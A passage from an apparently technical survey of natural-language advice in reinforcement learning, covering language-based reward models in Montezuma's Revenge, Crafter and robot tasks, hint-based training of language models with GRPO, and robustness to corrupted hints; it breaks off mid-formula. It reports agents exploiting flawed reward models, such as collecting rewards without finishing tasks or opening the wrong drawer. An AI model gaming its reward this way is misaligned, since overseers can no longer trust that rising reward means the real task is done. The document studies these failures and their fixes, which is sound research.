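### Three matching rules in Montezuma's Revenge

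Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn tested the effect of loose matching in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game of ladders, ropes and rolling skulls in which an agent exploring at random hardly ever scores. They took advice for three rooms from game forums. In room A1, the player waits for laser gates to switch off and reaches a gem. In room A2, the player goes down a ladder and along a conveyor belt, jumps to a rope, jumps over a skull, fetches a key and returns to a door near the start. In room B3, the player crosses on ropes, avoids a skull and grabs a torch.

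Real reward models make many kinds of error at once. To isolate the effect of the matching, Huang and colleagues wrote a simulated model that compared the agent's states and actions with target routes for each sentence. It used one of three rules:

- Rule 1 paid 1.0 only when the agent had fully carried out a sentence, in the right order.
- Rule 2 also paid 0.5 for a partial match, but kept the order.
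- Rule 3 accepted partial matches and dropped the order as well, so the agent could collect the reward for the last sentence first.

They also built a real model with a language network, an image network and a trained classifier, using 5,000 annotated clips of the game. The agents learned with PPO, a standard algorithm that changes the policy in small steps. Most also had a novelty bonus called RND.

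| Agent | Area under the learning curve | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | failed in all rooms | 0% |
| PPO, Rule 1 | 0.287 | 100% |
| PPO with novelty bonus | 0.550 | 100% |
| PPO with novelty bonus, Rule 1 | 0.608 | 100% |
| PPO with novelty bonus, Rule 2 | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| PPO with novelty bonus, Rule 3 | 0.051 | 16.7% |
| PPO with novelty bonus, real model | 0.069 | 16.7% |

Half-rewards for partial matches cut the area by two thirds compared with the novelty bonus alone. Under Rule 3, the agent in room A2 kept chasing the reward for the last sentence, "walk left to the door", which it could collect close to where it started. But the door needed a key, which the agent never fetched. The real model did about as badly as Rule 3, although the agent's movements looked more like those under Rule 2.

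The same table supports the charge that weak baselines made earlier work look better than it was. The third row shows that an agent with no advice and a decent way of exploring also reached 100% success, with almost twice the area. Someone who compared only the first two rows would miss this and report that advice had raised success from 0% to 100%. Comparisons with weak baselines are a general problem in the field.

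Even flawless matching gave only a modest gain over the novelty bonus, from 0.550 to 0.608. Huang and colleagues attribute the small gain partly to the advice itself. The forum players recommended the ladder, but the agent with only a novelty bonus discovered that it could jump and skip that stretch. Rewards for following the walkthrough draw the agent away from shortcuts that the writer didn't know or didn't mention.

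Learning did not slow significantly when the researchers left some intermediate steps out of the advice, because the agent could fill the gaps by exploring. When they left out all the actions and kept only the places to reach, learning took longer and varied more between runs.

Huang and colleagues also show that a reward for following text can be written in a potential-based form, so that in theory it doesn't change which policy is best. They attribute the slow learning to false rewards, which narrow the gap between what successful policies and partial matches earn, and so weaken the push towards the successful ones. The evidence comes from three rooms in one game, and in A1, the easiest, agents with language rewards learned faster than those with only the novelty bonus. The damage seems to grow with the number of steps an agent must get right in a row.

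### What a similarity score misses

The simulated rules showed that loose matching is harmful, but not how often real models match loosely. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied how often this happens in Montezuma's Revenge, Minigrid and Crafter. They tested CLIP and X-CLIP, a related video model, after training both further on examples from the games.

The researchers took matching pairs of behaviour and text and broke the match by reversing the behaviour, negating the text or changing the order of the steps. In all three environments, the models still gave many of the mismatched pairs high scores.

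Two weaknesses of sentence vectors can let an agent earn rewards without following the advice. Sentences with similar words tend to get similar vectors even if they describe actions with different results, as with "take the red pill" and "take the blue pill". A single vector also represents which events happen better than it represents their order. An agent can then earn the reward for "tidy the room before leaving" by leaving first, or by tidying half the room.

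Negation is an especially serious problem for advice because so much advice consists of warnings. "Do not touch the green blocks" shares most of its words with "touch the green blocks", so a program that scores how well behaviour matches text could reward an agent for touching them.

A score can vary even when the text means nothing. Fu and colleagues replaced the instruction for their robot arm with the word "None" in two tasks, pressing a button and opening a drawer. The program still produced a reward at every step, because "None" has a vector like any other text and some images happen to lie closer to it than others. The meaning of the text still mattered, since agents given "None" usually did poorly, and "Grab the white handle and open the green drawer" helped the agent learn faster than the less detailed "Open a drawer".

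In their door-opening task, such a reward led the arm to move to where the gripper should be once the door was open, without ever touching the handle. In an image, that position looks much like the end of a successful attempt.

### Agents that did worse with the words than without

During training, Huang and colleagues' agents received rewards over large parts of the map, and in Montezuma's Revenge they earned some for falling off cliffs. Yet in Crafter, the CLIP reward models had a precision of about 98% on test examples, meaning nearly all the pairs they accepted were real matches. Those examples came from expert play, but a learning agent spends most of its time doing things no expert would do. It also repeats whatever earns a reward, so it soon finds the cases the tests left out.

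The researchers compared two ways of producing language rewards. Pixl2R scores the latest image, and ELLM−, a variant of ELLM without its privileged game information, scores a short run of images. The novelty-only agent used DEIR. All agents learned with PPO.

| Agent | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Novelty bonus only | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
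| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| ELLM− | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| Pixl2R with novelty bonus | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| ELLM− with novelty bonus | 0.178 | 30.9 | 11.8 |

Without a novelty bonus, the agents with language rewards scored below plain PPO in every environment, though the differences in Montezuma's Revenge were tiny. In Minigrid and Crafter, adding language rewards to the novelty bonus erased most or all of the bonus's gains. The advice misled these agents even though the sentences were correct, because errors arose when the sentences were turned into rewards.

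Huang and colleagues point out that the study reporting ELLM's success in Crafter used internal game information and ready-made combinations of actions. When they ran ELLM in the unmodified game, it did no better than novelty bonuses alone.

Fu and colleagues found the same pattern on ten simulated robot tasks. With only the sparse reward for success, agents solved 37% of the tasks on average. With the raw language reward added, they solved 28%, and with the language reward alone they solved none.

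### Why a false reward hurts more than a missing one

Huang and colleagues then tested false negatives and false positives separately in a simulated reward model. For false negatives, they removed some of the correct rewards. For false positives, they kept all the correct rewards and added a one-time reward of 0.1 at some locations on the map. The false rewards did more harm than the missing ones.

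The comparison isn't quite even. Removing 20% of a handful of rewards deletes one or two, while adding payments on 20% of a map creates a great many. Their other comparison is easier to interpret. An agent with a novelty bonus and no language rewards at all is missing every one of them, yet it had an area of 0.550 in the three rooms, against 0.183 for the agent under Rule 2. (The 2024 paper reports the figures from 2023 again, so they are not a second confirmation.)

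Huang and colleagues explain the difference by treating the language reward as a heuristic, here a guess h(s) at the true value V*(s) of a state under the best policy. A pessimistic heuristic never exceeds V*(s). A false positive breaks this condition because it rewards the agent for a step it has not carried out, which makes the goal look closer than it is.

They build on a result by Cheng and colleagues from 2021, which limits how much the agent can lose through a wrong heuristic. Apart from a common factor, the limit is the sum of two terms:

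- the underestimates V*(s) − h(s), added up along the path that the best policy would take, with each step discounted by βγ
- the overestimates h(s) − Ṽ*(s), added up along the path that the agent actually takes, with each step discounted by γ

Here β is a number between 0 and 1 that decreases as the agent relies more on the heuristic, and Ṽ* is the best value the agent can reach with the altered rewards.

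The second term is more dangerous because overestimates attract the agent, so its path leads through states where the guess is too high. Errors further along the path are also discounted less than in the first term. If the guess is off by 0.1 at every step, with γ at 0.95 and β at 0.5, underestimates add up to 0.1 / (1 − 0.475), or about 0.19, while overestimates add up to 0.1 / (1 − 0.95), or 2. Loitering gives the same sum for the same reason, which is that the agent stays where the error is and keeps collecting it. A state with a guess that is too low doesn't attract the agent, but if the agent gets there by exploring, the real rewards still correct the guess.

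The theory makes the general point plausible, but it doesn't prove that every false positive is worse than every false negative. The argument compares upper limits on the loss, and actual losses may be far below them. It also assumes that the text names landmarks that every successful route must pass, which the agent that skipped the ladder showed to be untrue in Montezuma's Revenge. Finally, the theorem requires h(s) to be no higher than the best available value of r + γh(s′), which is stricter than requiring that guesses never be too high. A reward missing at one state can break this condition for the state before it.

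Pessimism also helps only up to a point. A heuristic that is zero everywhere never overestimates anything, but it leaves the agent with the sparse reward it started with.

### Paying once, and less for common matches

The correction that Huang and colleagues propose, called BiMI for "binary mutual information", accepts more missed rewards in exchange for fewer false ones:

reward = max(1[score ≥ q] − p, 0)

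The first part, 1[score ≥ q], is 1 if the match score between behaviour and text reaches a threshold q, and 0 otherwise. Huang and colleagues set q using pairs they knew matched, so that a chosen share of true matches would pass. The agent gets the reward for each sentence only once, and then the program moves to the next one. In the original methods, the program kept giving rewards for the same sentence until they totalled 2.0, so an agent could reach that total through many small rewards for wrong behaviour.

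The second part, p, is the share of steps in recent episodes on which the model counted the sentence as fulfilled. If the model detects "climbing the ladder" on 2% of steps, a match earns 0.98. If it detects it on 70% of steps, the detection is probably faulty, and a match earns only 0.3.

| Agent | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty bonus only | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
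| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 7.95 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI and novelty bonus | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |
| ELLM− | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| ELLM− with BiMI | 0.156 | 33.6 | 9.42 |
| ELLM− with BiMI and novelty bonus | 0.279 | 56.2 | 13.1 |

BiMI tripled the score of Pixl2R in Minigrid and helped a little in Montezuma's Revenge. Combined with the novelty bonus, it beat the bonus alone by more than 50% in the latter game, where the uncorrected language rewards had added almost nothing. Huang and colleagues suggest that the rarer rewards give the agent reliable points to aim for, while the novelty bonus helps it explore between them.

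In Crafter, BiMI lowered the scores of Pixl2R and ELLM− by 15% and 12%. The threshold alone had raised both scores slightly, so the loss came from subtracting p. One possible reason is that players must repeat some actions often in a survival game, and the formula reduces the reward for frequent matches even when they are correct. No version with language rewards scored close to the 19.7 achieved with the novelty bonus alone.

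Fu and colleagues instead corrected the reward by training two small networks on top of the frozen ones, so that images from successful attempts scored higher than images from failures. This training requires successful attempts, which an agent stuck in front of a door never produces. They therefore had a second agent, trained only on the environment's reward, take turns with the first within each episode. Average success rose from 28% with the raw language reward to 54% with turn-taking and 76% with both turn-taking and the added networks. None of the agents solved the two tasks that required picking up an object and then placing it.

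### Reward models in 2025 and 2026

Unlike CLIP (2021), many newer reward models are general models that take in a video and a text and output a verdict or a grade. *RoboReward* (2026) provides a training set for such models and a benchmark of real robot attempts that people have checked. It compares 22 models and finds that even leading general models make large errors, which vary with the robot and the scene. A much smaller model trained specifically on robot rewards was the most accurate overall. Better accuracy on the benchmark also led to better policies, in simulation and on real robots.

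False positives remain common. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, trained an agent solely on verdicts from a current general model. In a simulated assembly task, the model often output a success verdict while the arm was still picking up the part. The agent's rewards rose during training, but it never completed the task. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *VLAW*, found the same family of models too inaccurate to judge real robot attempts without further training. They trained one on attempts with known outcomes and counted an attempt as successful only if the model's probability for "yes" passed a threshold.

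Gumbsch and colleagues reworded the instruction rather than changing the model. A second model proposes new wordings, and a program tests each one on a few demonstrations. The search gives correctly rejecting unfinished attempts 100 times the weight of correctly recognizing finished ones, which fits the findings on false positives. If this preference goes too far, the search produces a wording that never gives a reward, so they run it several times from different starting points. The improved wordings led to better learning in simulation and on a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot.

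Rewording an instruction can also spoil a reward. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) scored 2,390 real robot attempts under 21,673 paraphrases of their instructions and counted how often the same attempt received both a failing grade (1 or 2 out of 5) and a passing one (4 or 5). When the paraphrases described the result instead of the action, or the reverse, this happened for 61% of attempts with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 30% with GPT-5.1, 16% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 9% and 11% with the two specialized reward models from *RoboReward*.

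Larger models were not reliably more consistent. The largest Qwen3-VL model contradicted itself more often than the mid-sized one. None of the general models tested is among the newest now, but this result gives little reason to expect that size alone will fix the inconsistency.

Reward models can still confuse one object with another. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle one of several drawers, using rewards from a recent model called Robometer. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points over training, but the share of attempts in which the arm opened the upper drawer instead rose by 10.9 points. When they trained the arm on the simulator's own record of success, correct attempts rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer attempts by only 1.6. On a real robot, the wrong-drawer rate rose from 8.3% before training to 24.2% with Robometer, compared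 with 10.0% with the true reward.

The reward model scored a success above a wrong-drawer attempt only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. It scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, because most failures were attempts in which little happened, and these were easy to recognise. The success rate alone also made the training look as if it was going well.

Luo and colleagues explain the double rise with a formula for training that limits how far the policy may move from its starting point. Under such a limit, the best new policy gives each possible attempt this probability:

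new probability ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)

Here r is the attempt's reward, and β sets how strongly the limit holds the policy back. Before training, 17% of attempts succeeded, 14% opened the wrong drawer and the rest failed in other ways. The average rewards were 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for the wrong drawer and about 0.18 for other failures. If every attempt earned the average for its kind and β were 0.5, successes would rise to about 30% and wrong-drawer attempts to about 23%, both replacing other failures. A false positive can therefore spread even if it earns less than a true success, as long as it earns more than the attempts it replaces.

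Researchers can therefore test a reward model before any training by running the untrained policy a few hundred times, labeling the attempts and checking whether the wrong-object attempts score higher than those they compete with. Luo and colleagues made such predictions for a task in which the arm had to stack a red cube and ignore a second one. Stacks with the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69% in the arrangement they had flagged and disappeared in the other two.

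To fix the reward, they had the simulator return every object not named in the instruction to its original place after each attempt, then scored new images of the scene. In these images, a robot that had opened the upper drawer seemed to have done nothing, and the average reward for such attempts fell from 0.61 to 0.19. With this reward, wrong-drawer attempts rose by only about 2 points, and success rose by as much as with the true reward. The method needs a simulator that can move objects back and an instruction that names everything the robot should move.

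## Advice given to the agent as an extra input

When advice is an extra input, the agent learns from the environment's reward when to follow it. An agent that loses reward by following a hint will follow it less, but how well this protects it from misleading advice depends on which hints it has seen, how often, and how clearly the reward showed which ones were wrong.

### The hint and its flag

In *Guiding Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Through LLM-Augmented Observations*, Jain and Grossmann add two entries to what the agent observes:

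o′ = {o, h, flag}

Here o is the agent's ordinary view of a grid, h is the hint, and the flag is 1 when there is a hint and 0 otherwise. The hint is a number that stands for an action, such as 2 for "move forward". Every few steps, a language model picks the hint from a text map of the grid, the agent's last five actions and the task. On the steps in between, h holds a neutral value, and the flag lets the agent tell this filler from real advice. The rest of the training is ordinary PPO.

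To see how a useless hint loses its influence, suppose the agent follows the hint with probability f and otherwise acts on its own reading of the grid. Following earns a reward of H on average, and acting on its own reading earns U. A basic policy-gradient method, which makes actions more likely in proportion to the reward they brought, shifts the log-odds of following the hint by this much per hint, on average:

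α × f(1 − f) × (H − U)

Suppose each hint is a random pick from four actions, only one of which earns a reward of 1, so H is 0.25. At the start of training, the agent's own choices are also random, so U is 0.25 and the agent has no incentive to ignore the hints. It begins to ignore them only once its own choices earn more than the hints do. If U rises to 0.85, then H − U is −0.6. With α at 0.1, an agent that follows half of the hints will need about 220 more hints before it follows only one in ten.

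An agent that has come to rely on hints takes longer, needing about 440 hints when it starts from f = 0.9 and about 2,000 when it starts from f = 0.99. It rarely acts on its own judgement, so it gets little evidence of how much better that would work.

The example makes learning easier than it often is, because the reward arrives after every step. When reward is sparse, the effect of each hint is harder to separate from the effects of everything else the agent did in the episode. The agent also learns only about hints of the same kind. Learning to ignore random action numbers doesn't teach it how to treat an unfamiliar sentence, and it can't learn this way whether to follow a message it sees only once.

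### Three tasks in BabyAI

Jain and Grossmann tested their method in BabyAI, a set of grid tasks with simple English instructions. In GoToObj the agent walks to the only object in a room, in OpenDoor it goes to a particular door, and in PickupLoc it picks up an object identified by its location. The hints came from Llama 3 70B, an open language model from 2024. They checked 30 hints by hand and found that 73% named the best action and that the model had read the map correctly in 76%. With a sample this small, the true share of best actions could easily be from 55% to 86%.

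| Agent | GoToObj | OpenDoor | PickupLoc |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hints | 100% | 74.2% | 17.2% |
| No hints, with the task text | 99.6% | 75.9% | 15.9% |
| Hint every 5 steps | 100% | 75.0% | 29.5% |
| Hint every 10 steps | 100% | 74.3% | 18.9% |
| Hints, with the task text | 100% | 77.9% | 20.4% |
| Perfect hint every 5 steps | 100% | 96.4% | 42.1% |

The hints made a large difference to the final success rate only in PickupLoc with a hint every five steps. Even that comparison slightly overstates their benefit, because the language model was given the task and the agent in the first row was not, so the hints also contained information about what the agent was supposed to do. When both agents had the task text, the gain on PickupLoc shrank from 12.3 points to 4.5. Better advice would have helped much more, especially in OpenDoor, as shown by the perfect hints in the last row, which came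 from a planning program.

Hints also sped up learning, but mostly where the task was easy. In GoToObj, the agent reached 50% success nine times as fast with hints (120,000 steps) as without (1.08 million). In OpenDoor, it was only 1.2 times as fast with hints.

The form of the hint mattered too. When a planner supplied perfect subgoals for GoToObj, such as "go next to the object", the agent did no better than without hints. This isn't very surprising, since the room holds only one object and the subgoal doesn't indicate which way to turn.

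Jain and Grossmann write that agents learn to ignore incorrect suggestions, but none of their conditions used deliberately wrong hints. The agents did tolerate a language model that was wrong about a quarter of the time. That shows only that following such hints helps on average, and an agent could benefit from them without distinguishing good hints from bad ones.

A proper test would also have to separate hints that are consistently wrong from the start of training from hints that become wrong later. If the hint is "left" whenever the correct move is "right", and this is true from the start, the hint is as informative as a correct one, and the agent can learn to do the opposite. The same hint would badly mislead an agent that had trained on correct ones. Using advice as an input therefore makes an agent unusually robust to consistent errors but unusually vulnerable to changes in the adviser.

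### From manuals to live coaching

The idea of giving an agent text to read predates these hints. In 2011 Branavan, Silver and Barzilay built a program that played the strategy game Civilization II using the game's manual. The program learned from the results of simulated games which sentences were relevant to the current situation. Watkins and colleagues note that Narasimhan and colleagues later used text to tell an agent how an environment works instead of which actions to take.

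Watkins and colleagues give advice while the agent acts, and then remove it. They call their method advice distillation, and it has three stages.

1. The agent learns to interpret simple advice, such as a direction to head in. The advice is part of its observation, and a coach rewards it for following the advice correctly as well as for completing tasks.
2. The coach steers this agent through tasks with simple advice, while a program records the richer advice that would have fitted each step, such as "open the blue door". A second policy learns to produce the same actions from the richer advice.
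3. The coach guides the agent through a new task. A final policy then learns to copy the actions without seeing the advice.

The last stage maximises the average of log π(a | s, τ), where a is the action taken, s the state and τ the task. The formula no longer includes the advice, so the final policy cannot depend on it.

Watkins and colleagues counted each piece of advice and each reward as one unit of supervision. In a simple maze, their method needed about a twentieth as many units as ordinary reinforcement learning, even including those used in the first two stages. The savings made up for those initial units after four new mazes. In a harder maze with a four-legged robot, the agent that learned from rewards alone failed for a long time but succeeded almost every time after a million units. The agent given advice had levelled off at a lower success rate because the advice was interpreted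 poorly and the final policy had copied those errors.

The method offers little protection against a coach who is wrong. The first stage rewards the agent for following advice, so it learns what the advice means but not when to distrust it. The last stage uses no reward, so the final policy copies bad moves as readily as good ones. When people did the coaching, Watkins and colleagues trained the final policy only on successful attempts. This removes advice that led to failure, though pointless detours in successful attempts would remain.

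An agent can fail to learn to use advice even when the advice is correct. If a door is always in front of the agent when the coach says "open the door", the agent may learn to open any door it faces and ignore the words.

### Why a language model can get stuck

Since about 2025, much of the work on hints has moved to training language models to solve mathematics problems. This is still reinforcement learning. The state is the text so far, an action adds the next piece of text, and an episode is one complete answer. The reward is 1 if the final result is correct and 0 otherwise. The problem is the instruction, and a hint placed next to it is advice.

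A common method, GRPO, has the model write a group of answers to the same problem and compares them with each other. Each answer receives an advantage, which sets how strongly the update makes that answer more or less likely:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If one answer in eight is right, the average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The right answer has an advantage of 2.65, and each wrong one has −0.38. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The same happens if all eight are right. When each answer is right with probability p, the chance that a group of G answers is mixed is

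1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ

| Chance that one answer is right | Chance that a group of eight is mixed |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 7.7% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 99% | 7.7% |

Hints can help when reward is sparse. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem learns almost nothing from it, but with a hint that raises the chance to 50%, it learns something on nearly every visit. If the hint gives away the whole solution, the model again learns almost nothing, because it succeeds nearly every time.

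Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, add a hint only when every answer in a group is wrong, and gradually strengthen it until a right answer appears. The model writes the hints itself, using a reference solution. In one experiment they trained on 4,500 problems that the model had never solved in earlier training. Its accuracy on standard tests rose steadily with hints but fell during training without them, because the model overfit to the few problems it could solve. On an ordinary mix of problems, the average gains over GRPO were smaller, from 1.2 to 2.0 points across three models.

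### How a model comes to depend on hints

The model gets no hints during the test, so what it learned with them has to carry over, which doesn't happen automatically. Liao and colleagues compute each update from the problem and the hint together, because the model had both when it produced the answer. When they left the hint out of this calculation, the update no longer matched the model's behaviour and training became less stable. But with the hint included, the update makes the answer more likely only when the hint is there.

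Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, measure the dependence directly. For a right answer τ to a question q with hint h, the hint reliance is

ρ = log π(τ | q + h) − log π(τ | q)

Reliance on a hint is near zero if the model would have been about as likely to write the answer without it, and large if the answer would have been very unlikely. The hint "Try factoring the left-hand side" suggests a step the model might have tried anyway and still leaves it to find the factors. Answers tend to have high reliance when the hint writes out the factors.

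Xia and colleagues prove that the chance of success without the hint is at least

p ≥ p_h × e^(−ρ)

where p_h is the chance with the hint and ρ is the average over right answers. If p_h is 0.5 and ρ is 1, the model must already succeed at least 18% of the time alone. If ρ is 5, the guarantee falls to 0.3%. The same inequality has a less comfortable side. For a problem that the model solves 1% of the time alone and 50% with a hint, ρ must be at least log 50, or 3.9, so some reliance is unavoidable exactly where hints are most useful.

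Their program trains a second model to write hints. The program gives this model one of the wrong answers and the reference solution, and rewards it more for hints that produce mixed groups with low reliance. The reward divides reliance by the length of the answer, so the inequality motivates the reward but doesn't strictly apply to it. Reliance on hints rose throughout training without the penalty for it, but stayed low when the penalty was included, and the hints also became shorter and more general.

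| Training | Llama 3.2, 3B | Qwen2.5, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No hints (GRPO) | 21.9 | 41.1 |
| Hints from the model itself (Liao and colleagues) | 23.9 | 42.3 |
| Learned hints, no penalty for reliance | 23.7 | 42.7 |
| Learned hints with the penalty | 24.6 | 44.2 |

The figures are average accuracies on six mathematics tests. Each training step took 3.8 times as long as with GRPO for the smaller model and 2.6 times as long for the larger.

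One of the published hints is false. The problem is to find the shorter diagonal of a trapezoid with parallel sides of 33 and 21 and other sides of 10 and 14. The hint mentions a triangle with sides of 14, 12 and 10 and gives the result as "just above 25", but the diagonal is exactly 25. About one answer in eight was still right, so the group contained both right and wrong answers and the hint was useful for training.

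Removing the hints during training is a simpler way to reduce dependence on them. *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) splits each reference solution into pieces and uses a language model to score each piece's importance. The hardest problems start with the three most important pieces as hints, and easier ones start with one or none. After every second visit to a problem, the program removes the least important remaining piece, so all hints are gone after at most six visits. Models trained this way averaged 62.6 on six tests, compared with 60.8 when the hints stayed throughout.

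Which steps a hint contains matters a great deal. In one problem about chickens, rabbits and geese, the chickens hide their heads at night and the geese stand on one foot, yet the difference between the number of feet and heads stays the same. The decisive step is to see that there must be as many geese as chickens. The model failed in all 16 attempts without a hint. It succeeded once when given the three routine steps before the decisive one, and seven times when given the decisive step and two that follow from it.

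### Training with corrupted hints

Fang and colleagues also deliberately spoiled the hints, a test missing from the BabyAI study. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on each version of the hints, then tested it without hints on AIME24, a set of competition problems, and the easier MATH500.

| Hints during training | AIME24 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 54.5 | 91.3 |
| Half of them corrupted | 52.8 | 90.3 |
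| A quarter of the pieces cut in the wrong place | 52.8 | 90.1 |
| Least useful pieces chosen | 51.2 | 89.4 |
| Importance scores randomised | 50.8 | 88.6 |
| Contradictory hints | 50.6 | 88.9 |
| Model before this training | 44.0 | 88.5 |

The largest losses were 3.9 points on AIME24 and 2.7 on MATH500, which Fang and colleagues call modest. That seems fair for AIME24, since the model kept more than half of its 10.5-point gain. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so 3.9 points is little more than one problem. On MATH500, however, clean hints had added only 2.8 points, and randomising the scores removed 2.7 of them.

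The experiment doesn't show whether corrupted hints are worse than none, because it doesn't include a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with the same reinforcement learning but without hints. The "No Hints" row in another comparison only repeats the model's scores before training. The researchers did train a 7-billion-parameter model with plain GRPO, and clean hints beat it by 6.1 points on AIME24 and 2.4 on MATH500. If corruption lowered the larger model's scores as much as the smaller one's, the worst hints would still be better than none on AIME24 and about the same or slightly worse on MATH500. This is a rough guess, since the two models may react differently.

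When Fang and colleagues gave the model correct hints chosen at random, it scored 49.2 and 88.2, slightly below its scores with contradictory hints. So a contradictory hint may do little harm beyond taking the place of a useful one.

The conditions were also favourable. The model already solved each training problem in 10% to 40% of attempts, so it could often find the right answer despite a bad hint, and the hints disappeared after a few visits. It would depend much more on the hint for a problem that it never solves alone.

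Some of the robustness may also come from simply ignoring advice. In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues (2026) inserted correct hints into a model's reasoning as it worked on a problem. The model often ended its reasoning at once, or began the next paragraph with "Wait" or "But" and went back to its own idea. To make the model use the hints, the researchers had to rewrite them in its own style and block such words for a while after each hint. A model that ignores correct hints this easily will also ignore some false ones without judging whether they are true.

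### Do outcome rewards filter out bad guidance?

Fang and colleagues attribute the small losses partly to the reward, which shows the model when following a hint has failed. *Selective Expert Guidance for Effective and Diverse Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Han and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a proof. In its method, a stronger model helps choose the next piece of text wherever the learner is unsure, so the guidance is closer to advice that proposes actions than to a hint in the prompt. The proof would matter for hints as well.

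1. Some answers come from the learner alone and some with guidance. A guided answer has an advantage of max(reward − average reward of the unguided answers, 0), times a factor that shrinks to zero during training.
2. If misleading guidance leads to a wrong answer, the reward is 0. The difference cannot be positive, so the advantage is zero and the answer has no effect on the update.
3. If all the guidance is misleading, only the unguided answers count, and training is no worse than ordinary GRPO.

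The second step is correct, but the zero comes from the formula, not the reward. The formula takes the maximum of the advantage and 0, which discards every negative advantage. In ordinary GRPO, a wrong answer has a negative advantage if the group also contains correct answers (−0.38 in the earlier example), and zero only if the whole group is wrong. When a model sees hints in its prompt, negative advantages teach it not to follow hints like the one that misled it. Discarding them keeps the model from copying the mistake, but also from learning to distrust the source of the mistake.

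The proof also assumes that wrong answers always earn 0, but in their experiments Jiang and colleagues gave wrong answers 10% or 20% of the full reward if they were in the required format. Suppose the format reward is 10%, and the learner's own answers to a hard problem are all wrong but half are in the right format, so they average 0.05. A guided answer that is wrong but well formatted earns 0.1, which gives it an advantage of 0.05. A right answer would have an advantage of 0.95, but if none of the guided answers is right either, the learner learns only formatting from them.

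The third step does not account for wasted attempts. Suppose the learner can generate eight answers per problem and uses guidance for four of them. If the guidance is useless, only the four unguided answers remain. At a success rate of 10%, the chance of getting both correct and incorrect answers in the group falls from 57% with eight answers to 34% with four.

The filter also accepts or rejects answers as a whole, so every part of a correct answer receives the same advantage, including any false claim that didn't make the answer wrong. The trapezoid answer, which was correct despite the false hint, would pass the filter, and so would any bad reasoning the hint had caused. Mahdavi and colleagues point out that a correct result does not prove that the derivation is sound.

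A filter also can't recover correct answers that the guidance prevented. Jiang and colleagues compared their method with one that shows the learner the first half of a stronger model's solution. These hints raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score by 1.3 points over training without guidance, but lowered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's average from 20.6 to 19.0. Jiang and colleagues think that the Llama model, the weaker of the two, couldn't complete solutions that another model had begun, and that the long hints disrupted its own search. By the definition of misleading advice used here, the hints misled the Llama model, and they didn't need to contain errors to do so.

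### Delayed, noisy and costly rewards

In mathematics, a program can check the final result immediately, with little computation and almost no error. None of these studies tested misleading hints in tasks without such a check, but some of the effects there can be worked out by arithmetic.

Delay makes the effect of a single hint hard to detect. Suppose one bad hint in a long task lowers the chance of success from 50% to 45%. The agent would need about 800 attempts with the hint and 800 without it for the difference to reach twice its standard error. If the hint lowered success to 10%, nine attempts of each kind would be enough. The filter therefore catches advice that ruins the task much faster than advice that makes success slightly less likely.

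Random grading errors can let in bad guidance through a rule meant to keep it out. The rule, a maximum in Jiang and colleagues' formula, replaces negative advantages with 0. Suppose a grader accepts one wrong answer in twenty, and all answers to a hard problem are wrong, with or without guidance. Guided and unguided answers then both earn 0.05 on average. In a formula that keeps negative advantages, the guided answers that the grader accepts have an advantage of 0.95 and the rest have −0.05, so the average is zero. Jiang and colleagues' formula changes the −0.05 to 0, which raises the average to 0.0475. The learner then moves towards the guided answers although none of them is right.

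Errors that the adviser and the grader share are worse, because no choice of formula removes them. Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, collect written criticism of a model's failed answers and have the model write improved ones. They add an improved answer to the training group only when the original group has scored very low. This worked better than always adding one and reduced the number of groups with no reward at all. A program checks the results for mathematics, but for open-ended tasks such as creative writing, a single language model provides both the criticism and the reward. If that model has a mistaken preference, its advice will push answers towards that preference and it will then reward those answers. The paper warns that training may reinforce such a bias.

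Some settings limit how many mistakes an agent can make while learning. In the example with random hints, an agent that at first followed nearly all of them needed about 2,000 hints before it largely stopped following them. That is easy to provide in a grid world but not on a robot, or where a person has to grade each attempt. For mathematical proofs, which have no final number to check, Mahdavi and colleagues avoided grading every attempt during training. They had a strong model check and repair a fixed set of solutions beforehand, accepted a solution only if repeated checks all agreed, and then trained a smaller model to imitate the results. Protection against bad hints then depends on the people and programs that prepare the data rather than on the reward, and the smaller model will copy any error they miss.

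## Advice as evidence about how the environment works

An agent that receives hints as input needs a great many of them to learn from reward which ones to follow. An agent with only one message about one game cannot learn this way, but it can still use the message by inferring which rules of the game would have led someone to write it.

Colas and colleagues built an agent that does this. It keeps a collection of possible rule sets, or theories, and weighs each one by

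P(T | E, L) ∝ P(E | T) × P(L | T) × P(T)

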